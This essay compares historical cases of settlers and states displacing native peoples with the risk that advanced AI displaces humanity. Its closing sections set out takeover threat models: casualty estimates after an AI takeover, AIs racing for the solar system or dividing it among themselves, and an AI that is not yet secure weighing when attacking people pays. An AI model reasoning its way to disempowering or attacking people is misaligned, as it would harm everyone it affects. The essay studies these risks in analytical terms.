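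Canada took over the territory in 1870, paying the company £300,000. It wanted wheat farms and a railway to the Pacific, and had little need of trappers. Between 1871 and 1877 it made seven treaties that covered most of the prairies and left the nations there with reserves of at most one square mile per family of five. When the bison disappeared around 1880, officials withheld food from hungry bands that would not move to their reserves. These peoples had kept their land for 200 years while the newcomers wanted furs, and lost most of it within a decade or so of the change to wheat. Canada was also much stronger than the company had been, so the change in demand may not fully explain the loss.

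### Sheep and cattle

Britain settled Tasmania in 1803, when perhaps 5,000 Aboriginal people lived there. By 1823, the colony had about 200,000 sheep, which grazed on the open grassland where Aboriginal people hunted kangaroo. The government supplied settlers with convicts to tend the sheep, mostly without wages, so the settlers had no use for Aboriginal workers. The settled districts covered only about 30% of the island, but much of the rest was mountain and wet forest, where sheep did badly.

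In the war that followed, Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. In 1830, the governor sent about 2,000 men across the island in a line to drive the survivors out of the settled districts. Over the next few years, the government moved about 200 people to Flinders Island, off the north coast. By 1847, only 47 of them were left.

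Another group of colonists, the sealers on the small islands to the north, did want Aboriginal labour. They kidnapped or bought Aboriginal women, who were expert at catching seals and seabirds, and treated many of them as slaves. But the women survived in places where their families could grow, and many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from them.

Cattle owners reached the far north of Australia in the 1880s, long after Britain had stopped sending convicts to the eastern colonies. They also began by killing Aboriginal people. The historian Tony Roberts estimates that colonists killed at least 600 south of the Gulf of Carpentaria by 1910. But white stockmen were scarce and wanted high wages, while Aboriginal men knew every waterhole and soon became excellent riders. Cattle roamed over unfenced natural pasture, so Aboriginal families could camp on their own country while some members worked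 for the station. By the early twentieth century, many stations could not have run without Aboriginal workers.

Owners of Australian cattle stations usually paid Aboriginal workers in flour, tea, tobacco and clothes. When the anthropologists Ronald and Catherine Berndt visited stations owned by the British company Vestey in the 1940s, they found hungry people in wretched huts and very few surviving children.

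Aboriginal stockmen and their families in the Northern Territory had stayed on their land for 80 years because their labour was cheap and hard to replace. In 1966, a federal tribunal ruled that the stockmen must get equal wages from December 1968. Owners were already buying fences, motorbikes and helicopters, which let them manage the same herds with fewer men, so many stations dismissed their workers and sent whole families away to settlements and the edges of towns.

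The Gurindji at Wave Hill, one of Vestey's stations, escaped this by other means. They had gone on strike in 1966 and soon demanded their land as well as wages. They won wide public support, and in 1975 the government gave back part of the land.

Labour can also become valuable too late to protect the defeated. When white shepherds in Victoria left for the goldfields in 1851, sheep owners were glad to hire Aboriginal shepherds in their place. But by then disease and violence had killed most of the colony's Aboriginal people.

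### The Argentine plains

In 1869, Argentina had fewer than two million citizens and an enormous amount of land. Native peoples held the plains south of the frontier and all of Patagonia. The government paid some of their leaders in cattle and supplies to keep the peace, but ranchers wanted the pasture, and each side raided the other's herds. In 1878, Congress voted to pay for a conquest by selling the land in advance, at 400 pesos per 2,500 hectares.

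Argentina's Conquest of the Desert lasted from 1878 to 1885. In 1879, the war minister, Julio Roca, led about 6,000 soldiers south to the Río Negro. He reported that the campaign had killed some 1,300 fighters and captured more than 10,000 women, children and other non-combatants. Ranches needed few workers, and Europeans were arriving in such numbers that Argentina's population more than doubled between 1869 and 1895.

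Even so, officials put the captives to work. They split up families and sent people to sugar plantations in the north, to the army and navy, and to houses in Buenos Aires as servants. The captives' labour was worth something elsewhere but not on the plains where they had lived, so it kept many of them alive but did nothing to protect their land.

In the Chaco, a hot forest region in the north, the government wanted workers from the start. The minister who led a campaign there in 1884 expected the local peoples to provide cheap labour for sugar mills and logging camps. Many stayed in the region and later picked cotton. In 1924, Qom and Moqoit labourers at Napalpí went on strike when the governor forbade them to leave for better-paid work. Police and settlers killed hundreds of them.

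The prediction explains what happened on these frontiers better than the amount of free land does, but it can fail completely. Spaniards on Hispaniola wanted the Taíno people mainly as workers, to dig gold and grow food. Officials counted about 60,000 of them in 1508 and 26,000 in 1514, and within a few decades hardly any remained as a separate people. A colonist who held workers by the governor's favour might lose them to a rival the next year, so he had little reason to keep them healthy, even though the colony as a whole needed their labour. The Spaniards also brought in captives from other islands and then from Africa.

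### Hotdogs and buns

Some people hope that trade would give even a far more capable AI a reason to leave us alone. Their argument relies on *comparative advantage*, Ricardo's discovery that a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
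| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Making 30 of each alone | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| The same, after swapping 30 buns for 15 hotdogs | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Both therefore gain if Freedonia trades buns for hotdogs at any rate between those two. At the rate they agree on, two buns per hotdog, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

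This proves that Freedonia is better off trading with Sylvania than ignoring it, but not that trading is better for Freedonia than taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky points out that the calculation assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Suppose that all work takes land, that Sylvania has enough land for 50 hours of work, and that Freedonia can build as many machines as it has room for, each as fast as one of its own workers. Freedonia then gains one hour by trading, but 50 hours by putting its machines on Sylvania's land, minus what it uses up in maintaining the machines and fighting the war.

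More generally, suppose that a field in the incumbents' hands produces *y* a year and that they need *u* of it to live. The most they can hand over in trade or tribute is *y* − *u*. If the power's machines would produce *Y* on the same field and need *U* for upkeep, the power gains more by letting the incumbents stay only if

*y* − *u* > *Y* − *U*,

leaving aside what it would lose by removing them in other ways. A family that produces 100 and needs 80 can offer at most 20. Machines that produce 300 and need 50 leave 250. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is some price at which the family can sell its work, but not that the family can live on it.

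Horses ran into this problem, though machines at first increased the demand for them. Railways replaced the stagecoach but brought so much freight to the stations that towns needed more horses to move it. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark notes that the number of working horses in Britain peaked only in 1901, at 3.25 million, and was below 2 million by 1924. He writes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that it would not have paid for the horse's feed.

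Around 1920, horses and mules in the United States ate the crops from about 90 million acres, or 3.6 acres each. A farmer who replaced them with a tractor could plant that land with crops to sell, so keeping a horse meant giving up income even though the horse earned no wage. American farms had about 250,000 tractors in 1920, 1.6 million in 1940 and 4.7 million in 1960, by which time nearly nine-tenths of the horses and mules were gone.

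Economists have good replies to this. Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that there will never be enough computing power for everything people want from it. Using it for jobs that people could do would leave less for jobs that only AI can do, so people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at every job. Smith accepts that this argument fails if AI's demand for energy or land prices people out of what they need to live, and suggests governments could reserve some of both for people.

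The best reply to the comparison with horses is that horses owned nothing. If the family in the example owns its field, it can rent the field to the machines' owner for up to 250, buy its food, and live better than it ever did by farming. Better machines then make the family richer, however little its own work is worth. But the family must rely on somebody to enforce its title against a tenant who does not want to pay.

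The Osage Nation lived on this kind of rent. When Congress divided the Osage reservation in Oklahoma into private plots in 1906, the nation kept the rights to everything underground, with equal shares for its 2,229 members. It still owns the oil, which brought members about $30 million in 1923. Congress had put many of them under white guardians, some of whom stole from them. In the early 1920s, at least two dozen Osage were murdered, many by people who wanted to inherit their shares. In 1925, Congress barred outsiders from inheriting the shares of anyone at least half Osage.

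## When rich states stopped settling new land

Georgia's lottery winners and the wheat farmers of the Canadian prairies moved onto Native land because they expected to live better there than at home. Few people in a rich country would expect that of a remote farm. In the twentieth century, several governments badly wanted to settle border regions, but their citizens preferred the city. These failures are the best historical evidence that an expanding power's wealth can protect incumbents.

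### Willing settlers

The political scientist Lachlan McNamee built a theory on these failures in his book *Settling for Less* (2023). In *Why states colonize*, a summary of the book, he argues that states settle contested land mainly for security, as Rome did when it sent farmers to newly conquered areas. A government can't tell which people in a disputed region are loyal, so it sends in members of an ethnic group it trusts.

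Governments are reluctant to displace people with settlers, because they have to pay for the conquest and then lose the taxes those people would have paid. Hariri (2023), in *Settling for Less*, a favourable review of the book, writes that they send settlers when the conflict over a territory is neither mild nor severe. If it is mild, they can wait a generation for schools to turn the territory's people into loyal citizens, and if it is severe, they may kill them.

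Settlers have their own reasons for moving, and often go where the government doesn't want them. China's Qing dynasty redrew the frontier on Taiwan four times between 1750 and 1790 to keep Han Chinese settlers away from the island's native peoples, according to *How Settler Colonies Fail* (2025), a review in the journal Spectre of McNamee's book. McNamee therefore thinks that scholars who see a drive to eliminate native peoples in every settler state have confused the state with its settlers. Sen (2023), in *Settling for less*, asks whether that excuses the state too easily. Settlers may have killed people against government orders, but that doesn't mean the government objected to the result. In Georgia and California, elected politicians wanted Native people gone as much as the settlers did.

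Whoever leads the settlement of new land, people must be willing to move there. Suppose a family can earn *w* a year at home and *r* on a free plot at the frontier. If *w* is larger, the government must pay the family the difference, *w* − *r*, each year for as long as it wants them to stay. The figures below are invented.

| Country | Earnings at home | Earnings at the frontier | Yearly subsidy | Capital value at 5% |
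|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 900 | 1,000 | None | None |
| Industrialising | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Rich | 50,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 800,000 |

By the last row, better tools have made the frontier farm ten times as productive, but settlers are much harder to attract because city wages have risen faster. In the inequality *V* + *R* > *C*, rising wages reduce *C*, which is what a power gives up by sparing the incumbents, because land it can't afford to settle is worth little to it. The amount of land the country already owns matters only if it changes what people can earn.

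### Two halves of New Guinea

McNamee's best evidence comes from New Guinea, where two governments tried to settle the same island. Australia ruled the eastern half for most of the twentieth century, and Indonesia took over the western half from the Netherlands in 1963. Both had security in mind. The Sydney Institute notes that Billy Hughes, Australia's prime minister during the First World War, wanted New Guinea as a bulwark against Japan. Indonesia wanted to stop the west from seceding. Both governments offered settlers free land.

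| | Indonesia, in the west | Australia, in the east |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on settlement | About $1.5 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| Settlers | 300,000 | About 1,500 |
| Cost per settler | About $5,000 | About $1 million |
| Result | Papuans became a minority in much of the west | Independence in 1975 |

Free land was enough to attract poor farmers from Indonesia's crowded central islands. Australian farmers could do better on the mainland, near towns and markets, so their government had to add farm subsidies and infrastructure. Few Australians came, and most of them soon left.

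Australia's reasons for leaving eastern New Guinea had little to do with kindness. According to Cooper (2024), in *Lachlan McNamee. Settling for Less*, many of the territory's leaders would have preferred it to become an Australian province. But Australia gave it independence, in part to keep itself white, because Australian politicians feared that millions of poor Papuans would ask for citizenship. The case is unusually useful because the territory's people kept nearly all their land although the power that ruled them placed a low value on them. A small *C* therefore seems to explain much of the outcome.

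### What the comparison leaves open

McNamee compares two halves of one island, which holds terrain, climate and tropical disease roughly constant. The incumbents and budgets were also similar. The comparison counts against the idea that ideology decides whether states settle new land, since Indonesia had hosted the 1955 Bandung conference against colonialism and Australia was a settler state with openly racist immigration laws.

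Comparing Australia with Indonesia doesn't hold the date constant. Australia made most of its settlement effort before 1960, while Indonesia moved 300,000 people between 1984 and 1999, when medicines and transport were better. Indonesia was also a dictatorship for nearly all of that time.

Local policy also differed. Hubert Murray, who governed Papua, the south-eastern part of the island, from 1908 to 1940, respected Papuans' autonomy more than most colonial officials did. According to *An Axe to Grind*, the settlers there owned plantations and mines but had almost no political influence. *Protective Colonialism* describes a belief, common in German New Guinea before Australia captured it in 1914, that white people were unfit to work in the tropics. People who believed this would have hesitated to farm there, regardless of wages in Sydney.

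The figures per settler are rough. *How Settler Colonies Fail* takes the million dollars from a 1953 study of what Australia would have to spend on each settler to succeed, and gives Indonesia's $5,000 as the cost of moving a family. If families had five members, Indonesia paid only $1,000 a head, which widens the gap. But Australia's roads and hospitals served Papuans as well as settlers, which narrows it. The Robert Menzies Institute's *Sir Archibald Grenfell Price, The Challenge of New Guinea* quotes an Australian speaker boasting of 5,000 miles of road and 4,000 schools. Even if nine-tenths of Australia's $1.5 billion had been for other purposes, each settler would still have cost 20 times as much as an Indonesian one.

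A more serious difficulty is that Australia had plenty of land as well as high wages. Java, where many of the Indonesian settlers came from, had about 800 people per square kilometre in 1990, while Australia had about two. Perhaps Australians stayed away because they had good farmland at home, as the argument from abundance would predict.

Japan helps separate the two explanations because it was crowded both before and after it grew rich. In the 1930s and early 1940s, when most Japanese villagers were poor, the government persuaded roughly 270,000 of them to settle in Manchuria, which its army had seized from China. Since then the country has grown rich, and its young people have left the countryside for Tokyo and Osaka. Japan had some nine million empty homes in 2023, and rural towns struggle to fill houses they offer almost free. Defeat in 1945 explains why Japan stopped sending settlers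 abroad, but not why its citizens turn down cheap land at home. Wages and city life explain that choice better than any surplus of land.

### China's frontier

McNamee and Anna Zhang studied the same change within a single country, China. After breaking with the Soviet Union in 1959, China began moving Han Chinese, its majority group, to the provinces along the Soviet border. About 300,000 people moved because of the split. In Xinjiang, in the far northwest, the government concentrated on counties where Russians lived. The Han share of Xinjiang's population rose from about 6% in 1953 to about 40% in 1982.

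Then China's coastal cities boomed, and Han workers went there instead. In 2020 the Han share was still only about 42%. Tibet has attracted even fewer permanent settlers. Most Han people think of it as backward and dangerous, according to *The Tibet-Aid Project and Settler Colonialism in China’s Borderlands*, and Tibetans call the officials who come for a posting and then leave "migratory birds".

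Other things changed in the 1980s besides wages. Relations with Moscow improved, so there was less reason to settle people near the border, and the government gradually stopped assigning people to jobs. In a comparison across many countries, McNamee finds that large-scale settlement becomes rare once average income passes about $6,000 a head, and China was still far below that. If wages did stop the flow of settlers to Xinjiang, the wage gap between the coast and the frontier must have mattered more than the national average income.

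The people of Xinjiang were still in danger after the settlers stopped coming. The government later locked up perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims and forced down their birth rate, which was also a form of displacement. The historian Frederick Cooper's main complaint about the case is that settlement was only one of China's methods for controlling the region, and it kept using the others.

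Cooper also points out that McNamee says almost nothing about the Soviet Union, which moved whole peoples while it industrialised. High wages elsewhere protect incumbents only if potential settlers can refuse to move. Stalin's government didn't have to offer subsidies, because it could put people on trains and forbid them to leave the places it sent them. The Russian landlords Domar describes had solved their labour shortage in much the same way.

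### When conquest stopped paying

Conquest did not always depend on settlers, since Britain held India for generations with very few of them. In 2011, the political scientist Erik Gartzke and the economist Dominic Rohner proposed a model of why powerful states lost interest in conquest altogether. The model treats conquest as competing with ordinary work for labour.

A simplified version has four quantities. Let one soldier be able to hold *k* acres, each of which returns *r* a year to the conqueror, and let the same man produce *w* a year at home. Conquest then pays if

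*kr* > *w*.

Suppose a soldier can hold 20 acres that each return 5 a year, and would produce 80 a year at home. Conquest then gains the country 20 a year per soldier. If a new weapon lets each soldier hold 60 acres, the gain rises to 220, and the country starts to build an empire. Fifty years later, the people it rules have guns of their own, so a soldier can hold only 30 acres. Each acre now returns 8, or 240 in all, but factories have raised what he would produce at home to 400, so the country loses 160 a year for every soldier it keeps overseas.

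Gartzke and Rohner use the movement of *k* to explain why empires have come and gone many times, and the steady rise of *w* to explain why the latest decline may be permanent. Returns to land and minerals don't keep up with wages, because a modern economy gets more of its income from skill and machinery. Relations between states also change. When every power shuts rivals out of its colonies, a country that needs rubber has to own a place where rubber grows, but it can buy the rubber once the others have stopped conquering.

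They tested the model with historical data, using energy use per person to measure how developed each state was. The results mostly supported the model, which usually fitted the data even better when they used iron and steel output instead. In that version, however, the combined effect of development and military technology was generally too weak to distinguish from chance. A larger problem is that cities, schools and newspapers also multiply as a country uses more energy, and any of these might turn its citizens against empire.

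### Other reasons empires ended

Cooper's objection to McNamee is about timing, and it applies to any theory based on slow economic growth. Europe had been building cities and factories since the eighteenth century, and for much of that time it was also building empires. It gave up most of them between 1945 and 1965, leaving colonies full of settlers at about the same time as colonies with hardly any. A lack of willing farmers can't explain why Britain left India in 1947. Cooper suspects that the Second World War and the changing balance between empires had more to do with the end of colonial rule.

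France still had many settlers in Algeria, where about a million Europeans lived when the war of independence began in 1954. It had more than 400,000 soldiers there at the height of the fighting, but left in 1962. This supports the view that nationalism and armed resistance, rather than a lack of settlers, ended French settlement there.

Many people instead credit law and changed morals. In 1960, the UN General Assembly voted 89 to 0, with nine abstentions, to declare that all peoples had a right to govern themselves. Gartzke and Rohner accept that moral pressure may have helped, but note that Western governments had ignored moral objections to empire for centuries.

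Portugal is a good test of whether moral pressure stopped settlement, because it was the poorest of western Europe's colonial powers and was under the same pressure as the rest. It sent more people instead of leaving, and the number of white settlers in Angola grew from about 44,000 in 1940 to more than 300,000 by 1974. Moral pressure evidently did not stop a country whose farmers still wanted to go. Portugal finally left after 13 years of guerrilla war in Africa had driven its officers to overthrow the government.

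Resistance and wealth seem to have worked together. Rebels largely determine how many soldiers an empire needs, and wages at home determine how much it loses by sending each one. A poor country that can just afford an army of 100,000 may find it far too expensive once wages have tripled.

Resistance therefore deserves more attention than McNamee gives it. *How Settler Colonies Fail* criticises him for hardly considering what indigenous people do or how their choices change the calculations of settlers and states. His own cases suggest that the effect of resistance depends on how expensive settlers are. When West Papuan separatists crossed into Indonesian territory from Papua New Guinea in 1984, Indonesia responded by sending many more settlers, especially to the border. When Palestinians rose up in 2000, Israel had fewer than 10,000 settlers in Gaza, heavily subsidised and about two hours'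 drive from Tel Aviv. It withdrew them all in 2005 and blockaded the territory afterwards.

### Land near the city

Israel is the obvious exception to McNamee's rule. Its income per head is higher than Britain's, but it keeps building settlements in the West Bank, and in May 2025 it approved 22 more. McNamee answers that most Israeli settlers live in or near Jerusalem, or elsewhere within commuting distance of a city job. The settlement of Ariel is about 35 minutes from central Tel Aviv. A family that moves there can keep its urban wage and get a cheaper house, so the government hardly needs to pay it to move.

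This answer saves the theory but narrows it considerably. Urban growth makes distant farms less attractive to settlers and land within commuting distance more attractive, as von Thünen's theory of location rent predicts. Australia's wealth protected Papuans partly because they lived far from Sydney, but Israel's wealth did not protect Palestinians near Jerusalem. Commuting also doesn't explain all settlement in the West Bank, since some Israelis have seized remote hilltops for religious or nationalist reasons.

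### Taking land without settlers

In *Le colonialisme vu d'Asie* (2023), Choquette objects that McNamee says very little about indigenous peoples who are still losing land in Canada, the United States and Australia, and so risks excusing rich countries. She also finds his definitions somewhat circular, because he identifies indigenous groups partly by features such as suspected disloyalty or mineral-rich land, then uses the same features to explain why states settle their land.

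Her first objection is more damaging, because rich countries often want land for projects that need few residents. In the early 1970s, Quebec began to dam the La Grande River without first getting the consent of the Cree who hunted there. The reservoirs flooded more than 10,000 square kilometres. About 2,000 people from the island village of Fort George had to move because engineers expected the altered river to erode the island. Montreal's high wages did not protect them, since people could use the electricity without leaving the city.

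Australia did much the same in the territory it had failed to settle. On the island of Bougainville, which it governed together with eastern New Guinea, a company in what is now the Rio Tinto group opened a huge copper mine in 1972. In 1969, police had used batons and tear gas on villagers resisting the loss of land for the mine's port. Anger over the mine helped start a civil war in 1988 that killed thousands of people.

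The dispute over Oak Flat in Arizona, a place sacred to the Western Apache, is more recent. In 2014, Congress ordered the government to transfer the land to another mining company in which Rio Tinto has the largest share. The company's mine would eventually leave a crater nearly two miles wide. In May 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear an Apache group's challenge.

These cases show that the Papuan farmers had been protected because Australians had better options than a plantation in New Guinea, and it took a great deal of money to persuade them to move there. Australia's total wealth mattered only because it gave its citizens those options. Where a few hundred engineers could use the land, incumbents lost that protection and had to rely on courts, public sympathy or their ability to fight. The same would be true if machines could use the land in future.

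### Rich states that still want territory

President Donald Trump said he wanted to acquire Greenland, an island of about 57,000 people, chiefly for American security. A shortage of farmland played no part in this attempt either. In January 2026 he called anything less than US control "unacceptable", as Verfassungsblog (2026) reported. He demanded the island even though the United States already had a base there and broad military rights under a 1951 agreement with Denmark, and so would have gained little from ownership.

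Later that month, at Davos, he retreated from his most extreme demands. *The Greenland Crisis* (2026), a Danish study, examines that decision. Van Rythoven, a Canadian political scientist, had expected the attempt to fail and warned that the stigma could spread to America's most valuable corporate brands. Such losses and the possible end of NATO belong in *R*. Annexation would have put Greenlanders under another country's rule but would not have required displacing them.

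Russia's invasion of Ukraine is much harder to fit into either theory. Russia has more land than any other country, and the World Bank has classed it as high-income since 2024. Since 2022 it has seized a large part of Ukraine, and millions of Ukrainians have fled. Rising labour costs have affected how Russia fights. In July 2024, the city of Moscow was offering men 1.9 million roubles to join the army, nearly two years' average pay. But oil and gas exports helped the government afford such sums, and enough men accepted them for the war to continue.

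## How far the historical cases apply to advanced AI

Australia gave up New Guinea, while Russia invaded Ukraine, so people can pick a reassuring or an alarming precedent for AI. How strong either case is as evidence depends on how people choose their cases and on how closely an AI would resemble a human state.

### What the frontier cases can show

People who study conquest usually start with disasters. The second volume of *The Cambridge World History of Genocide* compares nine cases of conventional imperialism with nineteen of settler colonialism, all chosen because they involved genocide and extermination. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects historical analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligence, so it naturally leaves out cases where nothing went wrong. When a strong people left a weak one alone, there was often no treaty or war for historians to write about.

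Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how misleading it can be to choose cases by their outcome. Many scholars believed that suppressing unions helped poor countries grow, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had all controlled their workers and grown fast. Geddes scored developing countries on how far they repressed labour and compared these scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia, but only 7% across the developing world, where the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Because East Asia had unusually high growth, choosing cases from that region was much like choosing them by outcome. Studying only the American West creates the same problem.

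Cases chosen this way can still refute the strong form of the argument from abundance, which holds that a power with plenty elsewhere always leaves incumbents alone. That claim makes scarcity a necessary condition for displacement, and *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* points out that researchers testing a necessary condition often should choose cases where the outcome occurred. Settlers in Argentina and California had land to spare when Native peoples there lost theirs, and either case is enough to show that abundance does not guarantee incumbents will be left alone.

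We can't use the same cases to estimate how likely an AI is to displace people. Many of them are linked, since Britain ruled Nova Scotia, Tasmania and the Canadian prairies, and the United States began as a group of British colonies. Events on one frontier also affected the next. According to *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, Britain settled New Zealand about 50 years after Australia, and by then it was embarrassed by its treatment of Aboriginal Australians and didn't want to repeat it. Even if the frontiers amounted to five independent cases and all five ended in displacement, a true rate of only 55% would produce that result one time in twenty. That rate would also apply to human settlers, not machines. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) accepts that his conquistador cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

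Optimists have no better figures. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with clashing goals overwhelmingly cooperate, avoid conflict or ignore one another. But that claim is about cases where all the agents have power, and the Potawatomi and the Aboriginal Tasmanians largely lacked it.

### Which way the differences point

Epidemics gave European settlers an advantage that an AI wouldn't automatically have. Smallpox helped Hernán Cortés conquer the Aztec Empire, though people still disagree about how much. *Predictions questions about conquistadors* gives 80% confidence that further study would put his chance of winning without disease above one in ten. The Acadians and the Kazakhs lost their land even though they had much the same diseases as the people who displaced them. Epidemics therefore made displacement easier but weren't essential to it,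 so the American cases probably exaggerate the danger to a healthy population of eight billion, unless an AI can create an epidemic itself.

Settlers were also hard for their governments to control. Cortés invaded without the Spanish king's approval, and squatters often moved onto Native land before officials had bought it. A single AI could make sure that all its machines obeyed, whether it decided to spare people or remove them. Leopold Pokagon's band stayed in Michigan because a state judge was ready to overrule the army, and people facing a united AI would have no such judge. A single AI therefore makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely than they were on human frontiers. Many AIs would be more like settlers, but their rivalry would not necessarily protect people. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* noted that Europe's colonial powers fought one another constantly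 while they conquered everybody else.

Settlers wanted the soil and water that Native peoples already used, but machines don't need farmland, so an AI could eventually put its industry where nobody lives. This difference favours people, and its effect should grow for a time as the AI expands into space, because Earth would become a smaller part of what it could reach. The land that settlers had passed over, by contrast, became more valuable to them as they filled a country. But the AI would first need factories that work in space, and it might eventually have a use for all the sunlight.

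The best historical evidence that an expanding power's wealth can protect incumbents comes from Papua, but it is almost no guide to an automated economy. Papuans kept their land partly because each Australian settler cost around a million dollars, including the income the settler gave up at home. Machines give up no such income, and if they can build more machines on the spot, hardly anything has to be moved there.

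An AI might also be able to spare people by giving up a far smaller share of its resources than any government has had to consider. In 1830, the Cherokees held one acre for every 43 that Native nations had already ceded. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, a share about 50 million times smaller. Governments' refusal to give up a fortieth of their wealth to spare a people therefore doesn't show that an AI would refuse to give up a billionth. This difference favours people, but only if the AI cares about them at all.

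Nobody knows whether an advanced AI would care more or less about people than settlers cared about those they displaced. Settlers shared many values with the people they displaced, and some Native nations found missionaries, judges and senators to speak for them. New Zealand's settlement followed the abolition of slavery in the British Empire, when a religious humanitarian movement was influential. The Māori kept more of their land and legal standing than Aboriginal Australians did, but they still lost the vast majority of their land. An AI might care more than the settlers did because companies train AIs to be considerate, and the settlers had no comparable training.

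### Would people fight back?

Greenblatt expects many deaths after a takeover to be a by-product of industrial growth. John Clark Levin objected in 2026 that people would not wait quietly for the oceans to boil. They would resist desperately, and either they would stop the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die while billions survive, Levin argues, the AI would have to care enough about people to choose a harder way of disempowering them, but too little to mind killing billions along the way.

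He supports this with comparisons. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths low until they are full, and armies protect civilians until they are defeated. Deaths can then rise very quickly. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

Levin estimates a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it causes extinction or leaves a tiny number of people alive in something like a zoo. If the middle outcomes kill half of humanity on average, each person has about a 33% chance of being killed. Levin also expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people. The 33% and 89% figures are consistent if a takeover is about 37% likely, which is the sum of his 29% and 8%. In that case, no AI takes over in nearly all the futures with few deaths. If an AI does take over, his figures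 imply about a four in five chance of extinction or something close to it, and hardly any chance that most people are unharmed.

Colonial history has many more middle outcomes than this. Removal killed perhaps a quarter of the Cherokees who were forced west, and California's Native population fell by about four-fifths. Wars usually ended before everyone was dead, because the winners wanted land or labour and the losers could surrender. Levin expects a superintelligence to have far more destructive power than it needs, just as people, within decades of Hiroshima, could destroy city centres tens of thousands of times over. He is probably right about the power, but the United States has had such weapons since the 1950s and has lost wars without using them. It had to consider its allies and voters, and an AI might not have to consider anyone in that way.

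Greenblatt had already answered a similar objection in the comments on the Redwood Research notes. He wrote that coups kill surprisingly few people, often because bloodshed would make them less likely to succeed. If an AI gained control slowly, killing people along the way would only provoke a stronger response, and by the time it was strong enough to kill everyone, it might gain little by doing so. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would improve its chances much more than killing 30%. A commenter replied that coup leaders limit violence because they want a population to rule and other countries to trade with, and that an AI would need neither.

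Another commenter suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war, which would hurt people much more than machines. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. That would be one of the middle outcomes that Levin finds very unlikely.

Levin's argument is strongest for an AI that people could still defeat. Christiano, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than a billionth by using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter thought that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with people's bodies. Soares replies in the essay that killing people sounds much easier than watching them all. He may be right, but a secure AI with even a small motive to spare people would have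 enough resources to watch them instead.

### One secure and patient AI with a small motive

If an AI had no rivals, nobody could stop it, and it would give up a billionth of its resources for people, abundance would protect people better than it ever did on a human frontier. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt describes an AI that expands at full speed until it can build shelters, slows down while it moves people into them, and then speeds up again. He expects this delay to last less than a month. Keeping Earth liveable and doing more of the growth in space should delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. At Ord's rate, a three-year delay would lose about 0.6 billionths of the reachable galaxies, just within the billionth that this AI would give up.

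The outcome depends partly on whether the AI reserves a fixed share of its wealth for people. One commenter imagined an AI that wants to do as much computing as possible, and assumed each person would need 100 times their weight in matter. Arranged as efficiently as physics allows, that much matter might do as many calculations in a second as all existing computers could do in three billion years. An AI that counted those lost calculations might refuse to keep even one person alive, no matter how many galaxies it had.

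Whether abundance protects people also depends on what the AI thinks they are owed. Some of Andrew Jackson's supporters weakly wanted to treat the Cherokees decently and had plenty of land to send them to, and the result was removal. Moving people into shelters would be the same kind of solution. The United States later broke its promises about Indian Territory when that land became valuable. An AI spreading through the galaxy would have less reason to break its promises, since what it had set aside for people would be a shrinking share of its wealth.

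### Several AIs in a race

When equal rivals compete for the solar system, abundance doesn't protect people and may put them in more danger, because it gives the rivals more to win. If industry doubles every year, an AI that falls two days behind loses about a thousandth of everything at stake, a billion times what it would lose without rivals. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover. Soares doubts the fighting would last long, because he expects one AI to get far ahead quickly.

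Humans would depend on the AIs reaching an agreement and on someone remembering to include humans in it. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* warned that AIs might divide the universe among themselves and forget about humanity.

Rivals can also help the weak by competing for them. In one version of Thompson's model, people can move their work from one AI's territory to another's. Suppose an AI can either seize 100 from them this year and get only 5 a year afterward, because many leave, or take 20 every year and have them stay. It does better by taking 20 if it values next year's income at least 84% as much as this year's. But the model assumes that the AI wants what people produce. If its machines could earn more than 20 a year on the same land, the AI would gain if people left.

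The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, allied with Cortés and won exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms. Native nations around the Great Lakes lost most of this kind of leverage after the War of 1812. While people still ran the power stations and chip factories, they could bargain with competing AIs in this way, but once machines ran everything, no AI would need human allies to win.

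### An AI that is not yet secure

An AI that people could still stop has to consider its chances of survival first. Let *a* be its chance of winning everything if it attacks people, and *b* its chance if it leaves them alone. If it values sparing them at a billionth of the prize, it attacks when

*a* − *b* > one billionth.

If the value the AI places on people is a share of the prize, the size of the prize cancels out, so the abundance of space doesn't affect whether it attacks. If that value is a fixed amount instead, a larger prize makes an attack more likely whenever *a* is greater than *b*.

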